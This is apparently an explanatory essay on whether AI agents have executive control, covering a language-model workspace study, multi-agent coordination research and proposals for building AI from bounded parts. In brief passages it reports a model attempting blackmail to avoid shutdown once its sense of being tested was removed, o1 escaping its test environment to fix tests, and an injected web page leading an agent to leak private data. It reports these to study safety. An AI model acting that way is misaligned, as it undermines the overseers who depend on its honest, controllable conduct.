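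The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the residual stream, so it might be only one of many places where the model represents a spider. To check this, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they swapped the outside part but held the J-space fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect had apparently passed through the J-space.

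Other experiments tested whether different processes can use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

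In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In terms of Ismael's ship, the model steered by its map when it answered questions, but not when it continued the text.

The difference also appeared when the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, across a range of layers. With the widest range of layers, the model could answer almost no questions that needed an unspoken step, but it could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of what the workspace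 would have held.

The workspace seems to hold very little at once. About 25 word patterns are active at a time, but many concern the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in any one layer. When the model was given a blend of two country names, its early layers represented the countries in proportion to the blend, while its later layers switched sharply to one or the other, somewhat like the ignition that Dehaene described in the brain.

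Workspace contents can affect an agent's actions as well as its answers. In one test, a model with access to a company's emails found out that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Its workspace contained patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it was representing the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

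Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery a landmark but point out differences from the brain. Their theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain's workspace also sustains its contents through loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. The model does have a longer loop, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one.

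That longer loop can carry more information than *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* suggests. The paper holds that all of an agent's internal states have to pass through the text, but as Gurnee and colleagues explain, a model can also draw on its internal representations of earlier tokens. The bottleneck is the boundary with the runtime. If the runtime replaces a long record with a short summary, the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

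The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. It also can't rule out important processing elsewhere, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space. The main results concern Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some findings on a model whose weights are public. His replication appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection that Anthropic invited. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

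Two other limits matter more for the question of control. The researchers did not find clearly separate modules like those workspace theory assumes in the brain, and they did not identify what determines which content enters the workspace. A workspace only makes content available, so the evidence points to an integration layer inside the model, but some undiscovered part may still select the content.

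### One model, several voices

A different kind of division appears in the text that models write. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, often write remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" and then try another approach. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason well partly because they simulate a discussion among several perspectives. The paper connects this discussion to Minsky's society of mind.

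Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models trained to follow instructions, then used another language model to assess the written reasoning. After adjusting for the length of the text, they found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. In one chemistry problem, the assessing model identified five perspectives, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions.

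The researchers checked the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But these debates really had several speakers, so a good score on them doesn't show that the judge found separate speakers, rather than changes of tone, in a text with one author.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal pattern that becomes active at words like "Oh!" in conversations. They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. When they weakened the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 24%.

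In another experiment, they trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. The model began to question itself and raise conflicting views more often, although it was not rewarded for doing so. They also trained models on either dialogues or monologues before this stage, using the same problems and correct answers for both. Early in the reward training, one model reached 38% accuracy after dialogues and 28% after monologues. Another reached 40% after dialogues and 18% after monologues.

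These experiments are good evidence that something about the conversational style helps, at least for small models and simple tasks. They don't show that the benefit comes from having several perspectives. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results against the target more often, which a single person can also do. The researchers' statistical analysis attributes most of the improvement to a direct effect of the pattern and less to checking and similar habits, but it may miss useful habits they didn't measure.

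The voices are also weak candidates for subagents. One network writes every voice in the text, just as a playwright who writes both sides of an argument is still one person, even if she notices a flaw in her own view. To test whether a voice is a subagent, someone could delete its objections and see whether it pursues its aim another way later in the same reasoning. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

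### Experts that are not a committee

A "mixture of experts" is a way of saving computation, though the phrase also suggests a group of agents. In an ordinary language model, part of each layer performs the same calculation on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative blocks for this calculation, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the scores, to the residual stream.

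Suppose each of 30 layers has eight experts and uses two of them per token. The word "chair" then goes through 60 experts, and the next word may go through a largely different 60. Each expert turns one list of numbers into another, and none of them receives the office's request, compares suppliers or recommends one. Training adjusts the experts and the router together to improve the whole model's predictions, and it doesn't require any expert to specialise in a subject such as law or chemistry.

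Like a central switch, the router ranks scores without any information about what they mean. But it selects calculations many times for each token, long before the agent has proposed an action, and it usually blends the results of the experts it selects. An expert that the router blocks has no other way of getting its result into the model, so we gain nothing by treating the expert as a subagent with an aim.

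Kim and colleagues' comparison of models also shows that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't produce the voices. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same mixture-of-experts design, but the voices are much more common in R1. QwQ-32B has no such experts, and it produces the voices too.

### Where to draw the boundary

Whether an AI agent built on a language model has an executive controller depends on what we count as the system. Within the model, the best evidence so far suggests an integration layer, in which many processes read from and add to the same stream. Nobody has found a part that receives all the relevant information and directs the others.

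If the system includes the runtime and the tools, the model looks much more like an executive. It receives the request and the results of earlier actions, selects the next action, and directs the tools, which don't make that choice themselves. It can do this even if no single part of it controls the rest, as may also be true of the basal ganglia.

The model is an executive with limited powers, though. The runtime can block its actions, shorten its memory and end its run. It usually does this through fixed rules that, like the checker in the purchasing system, limit what the model can choose but don't choose for it. If the runtime instead decides which step comes next and calls the model only to fill in a search term, the runtime is the executive. Engineers can build either kind of runtime around the same model.

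If we also count the system's users, where control lies depends on the design. In a bounded service, the office manager receives the model's recommendation and places the order, so she is the executive and the model is an adviser. With a Cartesian agent, she sets the goal and the limits, and the model chooses within them. She can halt the agent at any time by stopping the runtime, but to change which of the permitted chairs it buys, she has to change the request, the information in the prompt or the model itself.

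## When do many AI agents act as one?

The language model that plans an office's purchases can work with other agents instead of simple tools. The agents that search, check and pay may each have their own model, prompt and runtime. Engineers build such groups because they hope several agents will do better than one. Doing better wouldn't show that the group is a single agent, since a crowd of separate agents can also do good work.

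### Ways to organise a group

Independent agents work on the same task without communicating, and a program collects their answers. An orchestrator agent divides the task among workers, which report only to it. Peers message one another and settle on an answer together. A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also lets some workers message each other directly.

An orchestrator is an executive controller. Peers have an integration layer, which consists of their messages and the rule for reaching agreement. Independent agents have neither a controller nor an integration layer. An orchestrator needs fewer communication channels than peers do, just as a central switch in the brain needs fewer links than mutual inhibition.

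Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these four arrangements with a single agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, except that one model was no longer available for two of the sets. This made 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Groups and single agents had the same tools and prompts, and about the same total amount of text to reason with, so the experiment tests whether a fixed amount of computation is better used by one agent or divided among several.

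The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate for each group. For example, an orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, a relative increase of 81%.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
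| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

In the sixth set, which was command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, and groups with an orchestrator did 19% worse. Hybrids were the best kind of group for crafting and repairing software, but they still did worse than a single agent.

The run records show why the two extremes occurred. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulation and news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them left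 the agents less text for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues conclude that groups of agents help when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately. They also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. They call this second conclusion their most robust result, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest statistical check confirms only that groups tend to do well on tasks where one agent does well, and the estimate for diminishing returns from extra agents doesn't pass it. The 45% threshold matched the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, but each case rests on only twenty tasks. The averages also include exceptions. Peers helped a little with office work, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and adding an orchestrator hurt performance on the command line, where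 one agent succeeded only 34% of the time.

If the threshold is even roughly right, groups will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. They also cite supporting evidence from Mingyan Gao and others, who found that groups helped less as models improved and that the strongest models often did better alone than teams did.

Larger groups also spend more of their effort on coordination. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a group with an orchestrator and 44 for a hybrid. On the curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their data, the number of turns rises from about 24 with three agents to 69 with six. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this with firms, which can become more efficient as they grow and then less so. The best size depends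 on the task and the model. Groups running on one of Google's smaller models did best with seven members, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in groups of about eight. That second result measures only text use, and a group that uses little text may still build a bad application.

An orchestrator doesn't have to be the most capable member of its group. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models for web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, whichever company's models they used. The basal ganglia likewise seem to select actions without containing the knowledge those actions draw on.

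### How errors spread

In this study, the program that collects independent agents' answers only joins them, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. An orchestrator can compare its workers' reports first, and peers can challenge each other. The rate at which agents overlooked something already established was 24% when they worked independently and 8% under an orchestrator. But communication also causes errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These errors occurred at a rate of 2% with an orchestrator, 3% among peers and 12% in hybrids, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

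The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents wrote. Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks compared with 53%). The amplification figures also had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

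Across all six sets, peers succeeded 48% of the time, single agents 47%, groups with an orchestrator 46% and independent agents 37%. So pooling the agents' information helped, but on average it made little difference whether one agent was in charge of combining it.

### Why groups fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how groups of large language model (LLM) agents fail. Experts read 150 records of agents at work and listed 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely when applying the list, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM then applied the list to more than 1,600 records from seven systems, which failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks.

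Flaws in a system's design made up 44% of the failures. In the purchasing system, one such flaw would be the office manager never specifying when the payer should stop buying. Another 32% were misalignments between agents, as when the searcher learns that a supplier is closing and doesn't tell the others. The remaining 24% were failures of checking, as when the checker approves an order without comparing it with the rules. Some of these problems are easy to fix. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer, and its success rate rose by 9.4% when the researchers defined those roles better.

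Only misalignment between agents requires more than one agent. A single agent can also have poor instructions or skip a check, so the percentages don't show how many failures came from using several agents.

Later studies have added to this list more often than they have repeated the count. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in runs where agents discussed a problem over several rounds and still got it wrong, though its categories depend on the data, models and systems it covers. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), Cemri's group argues that each system needs a list drawn from its own records, because a general list can't include that system's tools and roles. The original 14 kinds of failure still did well in the group's comparisons, which suggests they remain useful but doesn't establish that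 the original percentages hold for newer models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses prediction-market forecasting to link particular failures to how agents are arranged. In one case, peers criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they fit what one would expect from groups that reward agreement or don't check evidence.

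It can also be hard to tell which agent caused a failure. If the payer buys the wrong chairs, the mistake may have started with the searcher. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that methods for tracing failures mostly rely on records of what the agents did, without explicitly using information about which agents could communicate. Some failures don't show up in tests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied a system in everyday use and collected failures that triggered no alarm and that people discovered hours to months later.

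### Does one aim predict the whole?

One way to tell a unified system from a crowd is to describe it as a single agent, with one set of beliefs and aims, and compare how well this predicts its behavior with how well a description of its parts does. List and Kulveit both rely on something like this test when they call companies agents. A complete simulation of the parts would always predict at least as well as a description of the whole, so a fair comparison must also consider the length of each description.

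Suppose the office has bought chairs 100 times from eight suppliers, and an investigator has all the price lists. Picking out one of eight suppliers takes three yes-or-no answers, or bits, so listing the supplier for every purchase takes 300 bits. The description "it buys the cheapest allowed offer" might take 50 bits and match 96 of the purchases. Correcting each of the four exceptions takes about ten bits to specify the purchase and its supplier, so the total is about 90 bits. If separate rules for the planner, searcher, checker and payer match every purchase but take 200 bits, the single aim is the better description.

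Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to identifying agents by how much ascribing an aim to them shortens a description of their behaviour. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description is already too short to compress. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as an agent that aims to stop the water.

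### Would it act differently if its actions had different consequences?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices had different effects. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that customers had become less sensitive to them. The definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size even if the pipe became wider.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares, starting in the middle. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese when it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left. The chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left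 90% of the time, the chances are reversed. A mouse that learns about the change and starts going left passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues make this precise by adding a second kind of variable to a causal diagram. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on the others, and the mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes the mechanism behind the position or the cheese and checks whether the decision rule changes too. The change has to last for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it, because the mouse couldn't adapt to a single move of the cheese that it had no way to discover.

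The result can depend on what is counted as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. The same reasoning applies to programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. A language model that has finished training may still pass without any change to its internal settings, because it can respond to new information in its prompt.

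The test can also tell one agent from several, because it identifies which outcomes each decision responds to. If the searcher, checker and payer all change what they do when the chairs turn out to be bad, they are serving one aim. But a searcher that responds only to its commission and a checker that responds only to the penalties for breaking rules are two agents with different aims.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same system can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and their method finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. The paper also objects that the method can't be applied in practice. Kenton and colleagues hope to automate it where experiments are easy to run, as in software. For example, an office manager can rerun a purchasing program with different delivery results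 far more easily than an economist can rerun a firm.

### Information that no part has alone

Christoph Riedl looks for unity in how information is spread across a group. He measures synergy, which is information that parts provide only jointly. For example, a landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the position of one switch gives no information about the light, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. The switches therefore provide one bit of synergy about the light.

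Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses several measures of synergy. One of them is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here V is a measurement of the whole group, Xₖ is what agent k is doing, and I is the number of bits of information one variable gives about another. If S is positive, the group's present state gives more information about the group's next state than the agents' separate states do when their contributions are added up.

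He applied these measures to a guessing game. Ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 437 and the guesses add up to 430. If every agent adds 1, the total jumps to 440. If every agent then subtracts 1, it drops back to 430, and this can go on forever. If instead seven agents add 1 and the other three repeat their guesses, the group hits the target.

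Riedl ran 600 groups, 200 with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Agents in many groups settled into different roles, most often with the third prompt. The guesses of sets of three agents helped predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Even then, the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to those of the most informative pair, so the agents seem to have aligned with the shared feedback more than they formed complicated combinations.

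When Riedl pooled the groups, synergy was above chance with all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups passed a significance test individually, and about 5% would pass by chance. The evidence therefore comes from many weak signals, and the measure can't reliably identify a particular group as unified. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents have in common) predicted success alone, but groups with more of both were more likely to succeed. Three other models gave broadly similar results, while a much smaller one mostly kept overshooting. All these results come from one game that requires agents to do different things, which suits the measure unusually well.

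### The tests applied to the purchasing system

In the purchasing system, a planner could command the searcher, checker and payer, or all four could work from a shared record. Both versions buy the cheapest allowed offer, so we can predict both equally well by assuming they have that single aim.

To compare their synergy, suppose there are only two suppliers, equally likely to be cheaper. Half the time the checker allows the cheaper one, and otherwise the order goes to the other. With the shared record, the searcher's entry (which supplier is cheaper) and the checker's entry (whether that supplier is allowed) together determine who gets paid, but either entry alone leaves each supplier with an even chance. If V is the supplier in line for the order, V gives one bit of information about the payment and no part alone gives any, so S = 1 − 0 = 1.

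With the planner in command, an investigator who looks just after it has chosen can predict the payment from the planner alone, so S = 1 − 1 = 0. If the planner has sent its choice to the other three agents, the investigator can predict the payment from any one of the four, so S = 1 − 4 = −3. Riedl notes that redundancy can make this measure negative even where there is synergy. A group under tight command can therefore score lower than a loose one. The score also depends on what counts as a part. An investigator who counted the shared record as a part would get zero for the version with that record as well.

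For the causal test, suppose the cheapest supplier's chairs start breaking after a month. A planner that reads the staff's complaints would switch suppliers and pass, but one that only compares prices would not. The shared-record version passes if the checker forbids suppliers that get complaints, and fails if its rules are fixed.

| Version | Does one aim predict it well? | Would it switch suppliers? | Synergy (S) |
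|---|---|---|---|
| Planner in command, reads complaints | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Planner in command, compares only prices | Yes | No | 0 |
| Shared record, fixed rules | Yes | No | 1 |
| Shared record, checker reads complaints | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The tests give the most clearly conflicting results for the shared record with fixed rules. We can predict its purchases from one aim, and its information is spread across the parts, but it keeps buying chairs that break. The causal test seems the best guide, since an agent should choose based on its aim, and this system's choices don't depend on whether the chairs work. Knowing in advance that it fails this test is also useful, because the other two tests would give the same results until the first chair broke. The office manager would presumably change the rules once that happened, so the system passes if it includes her, much as the thermostat passes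 if it includes its designers.

The synergy score comes closer than the causal test to showing whether an agent has one controller or is put together from parts. It distinguishes a choice that one part makes from a choice that arises from several, whereas either kind of system can pass or fail the causal test.

### Can simple agents add up to a more capable one?

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that a group can have more agency than any of its members. Building on the causal test, they define a system as having functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Systems can meet these conditions to different degrees. A thermostat acts but doesn't adapt, while a language model can adapt to what is in its prompt.

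A group can meet these conditions even if no member fully meets them. In the purchasing system, one agent could predict how long each supplier's chairs will last, another could record when they break, and a third could lower a supplier's rating when its chairs break sooner than predicted. No agent has to work out alone which supplier to trust, but the group adapts when a supplier gets worse. Miehling and colleagues expect groups to improve in a similar way if agents share how confident they are and adjust to one another.

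Groups of agents may also acquire new goals. If a person asks one agent to furnish an office, and that agent tells a second to find a cheaper supplier abroad, the second has a goal that no person gave it. Although the first agent only chose a means and the second only follows instructions, together they have set themselves a new goal. Miehling and colleagues argue that the original request constrains each new goal less as such chains get longer.

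They report no experiments, and they accept that these abilities don't emerge automatically. The Minecraft results show that interaction can also make a group less capable than one of its members working alone. But the argument depends only on some groups gaining from interaction, as the groups that did financial analysis did.

A stronger objection is that a group's coordinated output doesn't have to mean its members share an aim. The two light switches have synergy but no aims. Riedl's groups showed synergy even with the plain prompt, when their guesses were poorly aligned with the goal, and he warns against taking this as a sign of sophisticated cognition. The purchasing system could also look united while one member pursued a different aim. If the searcher earns a commission from one supplier, nobody will notice as long as that supplier is the cheapest. Once that supplier's prices rise,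 the searcher may start leaving out other suppliers' offers. An investigator can check for this in advance by running the system with prices that make the commission conflict with the office's interests.

This objection shows that coordination doesn't prove shared aims, but a group may not need shared aims to be an agent. List counts groups in lasting internal conflict as agents, and a company can pursue profit although its employees work for their wages. If the checker compares the searcher's offers with published prices and rejects incomplete lists, the system will keep buying the cheapest chairs that work, even though the searcher's only aim is its commission.

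## What is the case for building AI out of limited parts?

Some researchers would build all advanced AI from limited parts. Each part would do one job, and the parts would check one another's work, as the office's checker checks the work of a searcher that earns a commission.

Limited parts can be easier to test and replace, as the payer in the purchasing system shows. Suppose it can only send money to eight approved suppliers, needs the checker's approval, and has a limit of $5,000. A tester can try every supplier with and without approval, for amounts below, at and above the limit, which makes 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 cases. A single agent that reads emails, searches the web and holds the bank password could receive any text, so no list of cases would cover every input. The payer is also easy to replace, because a new one only has to give the right results in the same 48 cases. If the office gets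 the wrong chairs, people can use the messages between the parts to help find where the mistake began.

The payer also needs no aim beyond making the current payment. Many writers on AI safety fear that a capable system with a lasting aim would try to gain money and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any aim. A payer that keeps nothing from one order to the next has no later plans that money or survival could help.

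### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler extends this idea to advanced AI in general. He expects a growing collection of services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, and argues against the expectation that the most capable AI will be a single agent that keeps improving itself until it surpasses people at everything. Each service does a bounded task for a client, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and some services develop new services. At the EA Global conference (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people usually take to mean an agent.

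His example of a safe but extremely capable service is translation. A translation system would benefit from knowing more chemistry, history and psychology than any person. But its task is to turn one text into another, and that knowledge gives it no reason to do anything else.

A collection of AI services could still improve very quickly. If AI can gradually take over every human task, that includes AI research tasks such as designing chips, writing training methods and testing models. Separate services can do these jobs, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. Developers could also keep each finished product unchanged while they test it. Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because a service that builds new services could supply whatever a client wanted from an agent.

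Dividing a system into parts gives developers several ways to limit each part without understanding its inner workings. They can restrict what information it receives, return it to an earlier state after each task, train it only on its speciality, and have competing systems criticise its proposals. Drexler adds that strong pressure for efficiency also limits a service, because anything it does beyond its task wastes time and computing power. That holds only if the extra activity lowers the score developers use to select services. If they select for market share, flattering customers may raise the score, and Drexler warns of systems that please the people they harm.

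He also predicts that people will keep the most important decisions. They will let machines act when speed matters, such as when a missile is approaching. Long-term strategy leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can just as well give people a list of excellent options. He seems right about the time available, but a leader who always takes the first option on the list has kept very little control.

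### One model in many roles

Large language models didn't fit Drexler's 2019 proposal well, because a single model can translate, write code and plan a holiday. In 2023 he adapted the proposal to them, calling the new version "role architectures". The same general model can fill many narrow roles, each with its own prompt, information and permitted actions. For example, one copy proposes plans, another looks for faults in them, a third explains the remaining options, and a person chooses. The limits on each copy now come mostly from its role, since the model can do far more than any role requires.

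Each copy starts with the same settings and no memory of earlier tasks, works on one short task, and then stops. Where a system needs lasting memory, Drexler wants it in a form that people can inspect. He also wants each step to risk little, so that the system can survive a serious mistake now and then from a model that usually does roughly what people want. In the office, the payer could order one chair before ordering the other nineteen.

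Extra roles are easy to add, since another critic may need only another prompt, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. If two critics each miss 10% of bad offers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad offers get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same offers, 10% still get through. The 2019 version relied on diverse, independent systems to check each other, and role architectures lose some of that protection unless the roles use different models.

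### Dividing agency into four

Neither proposal specifies which parts of an agent are worth separating. The essay *Decomposing Agency* (2024) suggests four features that an agent has in some form: goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan, and the capacity to carry out a plan. In a person they are thoroughly mixed, but different systems can supply them. The essay calls the connections between these systems scaffolding. In the purchasing system, the division could look like this:

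| Feature | Who supplies it | What is missing without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The office manager, in a written request for twenty comfortable chairs | Any way to find or buy them |
| Situational awareness | The searcher, with prices, stock and delivery dates | A reason to prefer one offer |
| Planning | The planner, which turns the request and the offers into a proposed order | Information about suppliers and access to money |
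| Capacity to act | The payer, with access to the bank account | A choice of what to buy |

The checker would belong to the scaffolding, because it controls whether the planner's proposal reaches the payer.

People already divide agency in several ways. Someone who describes a problem to a coach relies on the coach only for planning. A patient who follows a doctor's treatment plan also relies on the doctor's view of the situation, and a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal. Each arrangement calls for a different safeguard. If the office manager gives the planner the list of offers, she can check its proposal against that list, but if the planner finds the offers itself, she also has to worry about what it left out.

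The most useful separation for safety would be between planning and goals. A planner can work out how to reach a goal without having that goal itself, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob anyone. A planner with no goals of its own should therefore plan equally well for any goal it is given. An engineer could test this by asking for plans to buy the cheapest chairs, the heaviest chairs and the chairs from one particular supplier, and checking whether any of the plans is noticeably worse.

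It may be hard to train a strong general planner that passes. The essay says developers might accidentally give a planner hidden motives, and it doesn't claim that separated systems are easy or efficient to build. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still pursuing its assigned task, so this is weak evidence that it had an aim of its own, but it does show that a narrow assignment won't by itself keep a model to the methods its developers intended.

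### Bounding the parts on purpose

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a recent position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, sets out a research programme for building AI out of limited parts. It proposes deliberately restricting each agent's memory, data or computing power to control what the agent can do, and then combining the agents into a system that can do more than any of them alone. Developers normally treat shortages of these resources as an obstacle.

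An agent is bounded, in their sense, if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions keep it from achieving every goal in some set perfectly, or from doing so without giving anything up. A calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving theorems, so whether it is bounded depends on the goals in question. To weaken an agent, a developer has to restrict a resource it depends on, and which resource that is depends on how the agent works. A chess program that looks up stored positions gets better with more memory but not with more time to think, while one that searches ahead does get better with more time.

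Hyland and colleagues would give each agent a clear scope for what it can observe, infer, do and try to achieve. For example, no single agent should be able to read private data, read untrusted web pages and also send messages to outsiders. An agent that could do all three might follow hidden instructions on a web page and send the private data to whoever wrote them. In the office, the searcher would read suppliers' websites without seeing the bank details, while the payer would hold the bank details and never open a website. They would limit the orchestrator too, because an orchestrator with unlimited information and authority would bring back the single powerful agent at a higher level.

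They expect benefits beyond easier testing:

- The office could trace a failure to one agent and repair it without retraining the rest.
- An agent that sees only the data for its own task can't leak the rest.
- Regulators could certify a bounded agent against a short description of its job.
- Once a general model has worked out how to do something, a smaller and cheaper specialist could take over the routine.

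In return, they accept less general ability for the same amount of computing power.

The paper reports no experiments and relies heavily on comparisons with cells, firms and markets, and on people's long experience of governing institutions. That experience is an advantage, though it comes from institutions whose members think at human speed and can't copy themselves. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Nobody has a theory that predicts which limit will remove which ability. Existing methods for shrinking a model generally try to preserve its abilities, but this programme needs methods that remove some and leave the rest. Researchers also have to find out which tasks suit bounded systems, and how to verify properties of the whole system as well as of each part.

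Some useful abilities may also be inseparable from dangerous ones. A planner that can negotiate a discount has to understand what persuades people, and it could use that knowledge on the office manager. Where training can't limit a part's abilities, the paper proposes limiting its permissions instead, by separating planning from execution and proposals from approval.

### The pressure to build whole agents

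Limited systems also have to compete with less limited ones, and the writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will lose. He is writing about "tool AIs", which give people information and leave every action to them. He thinks they will be less intelligent than agents and worse economically.

The economic argument starts from how slow people are. Suppose an order takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of the office manager's time. If the software becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11, and removing the manager as well cuts it to one. With the manager still involved, even infinitely fast software can't get the total below ten. As the software improves, she accounts for more of the delay and probably catches fewer mistakes. Gwern describes a similar change in chess contests where people teamed up with computers. At first grandmasters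 chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the people mainly picked from the computer's suggestions, and eventually they lost games because of their own mistakes.

Customers also want results more than advice. The office needs chairs, and a list of good ones only partly helps. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remain.

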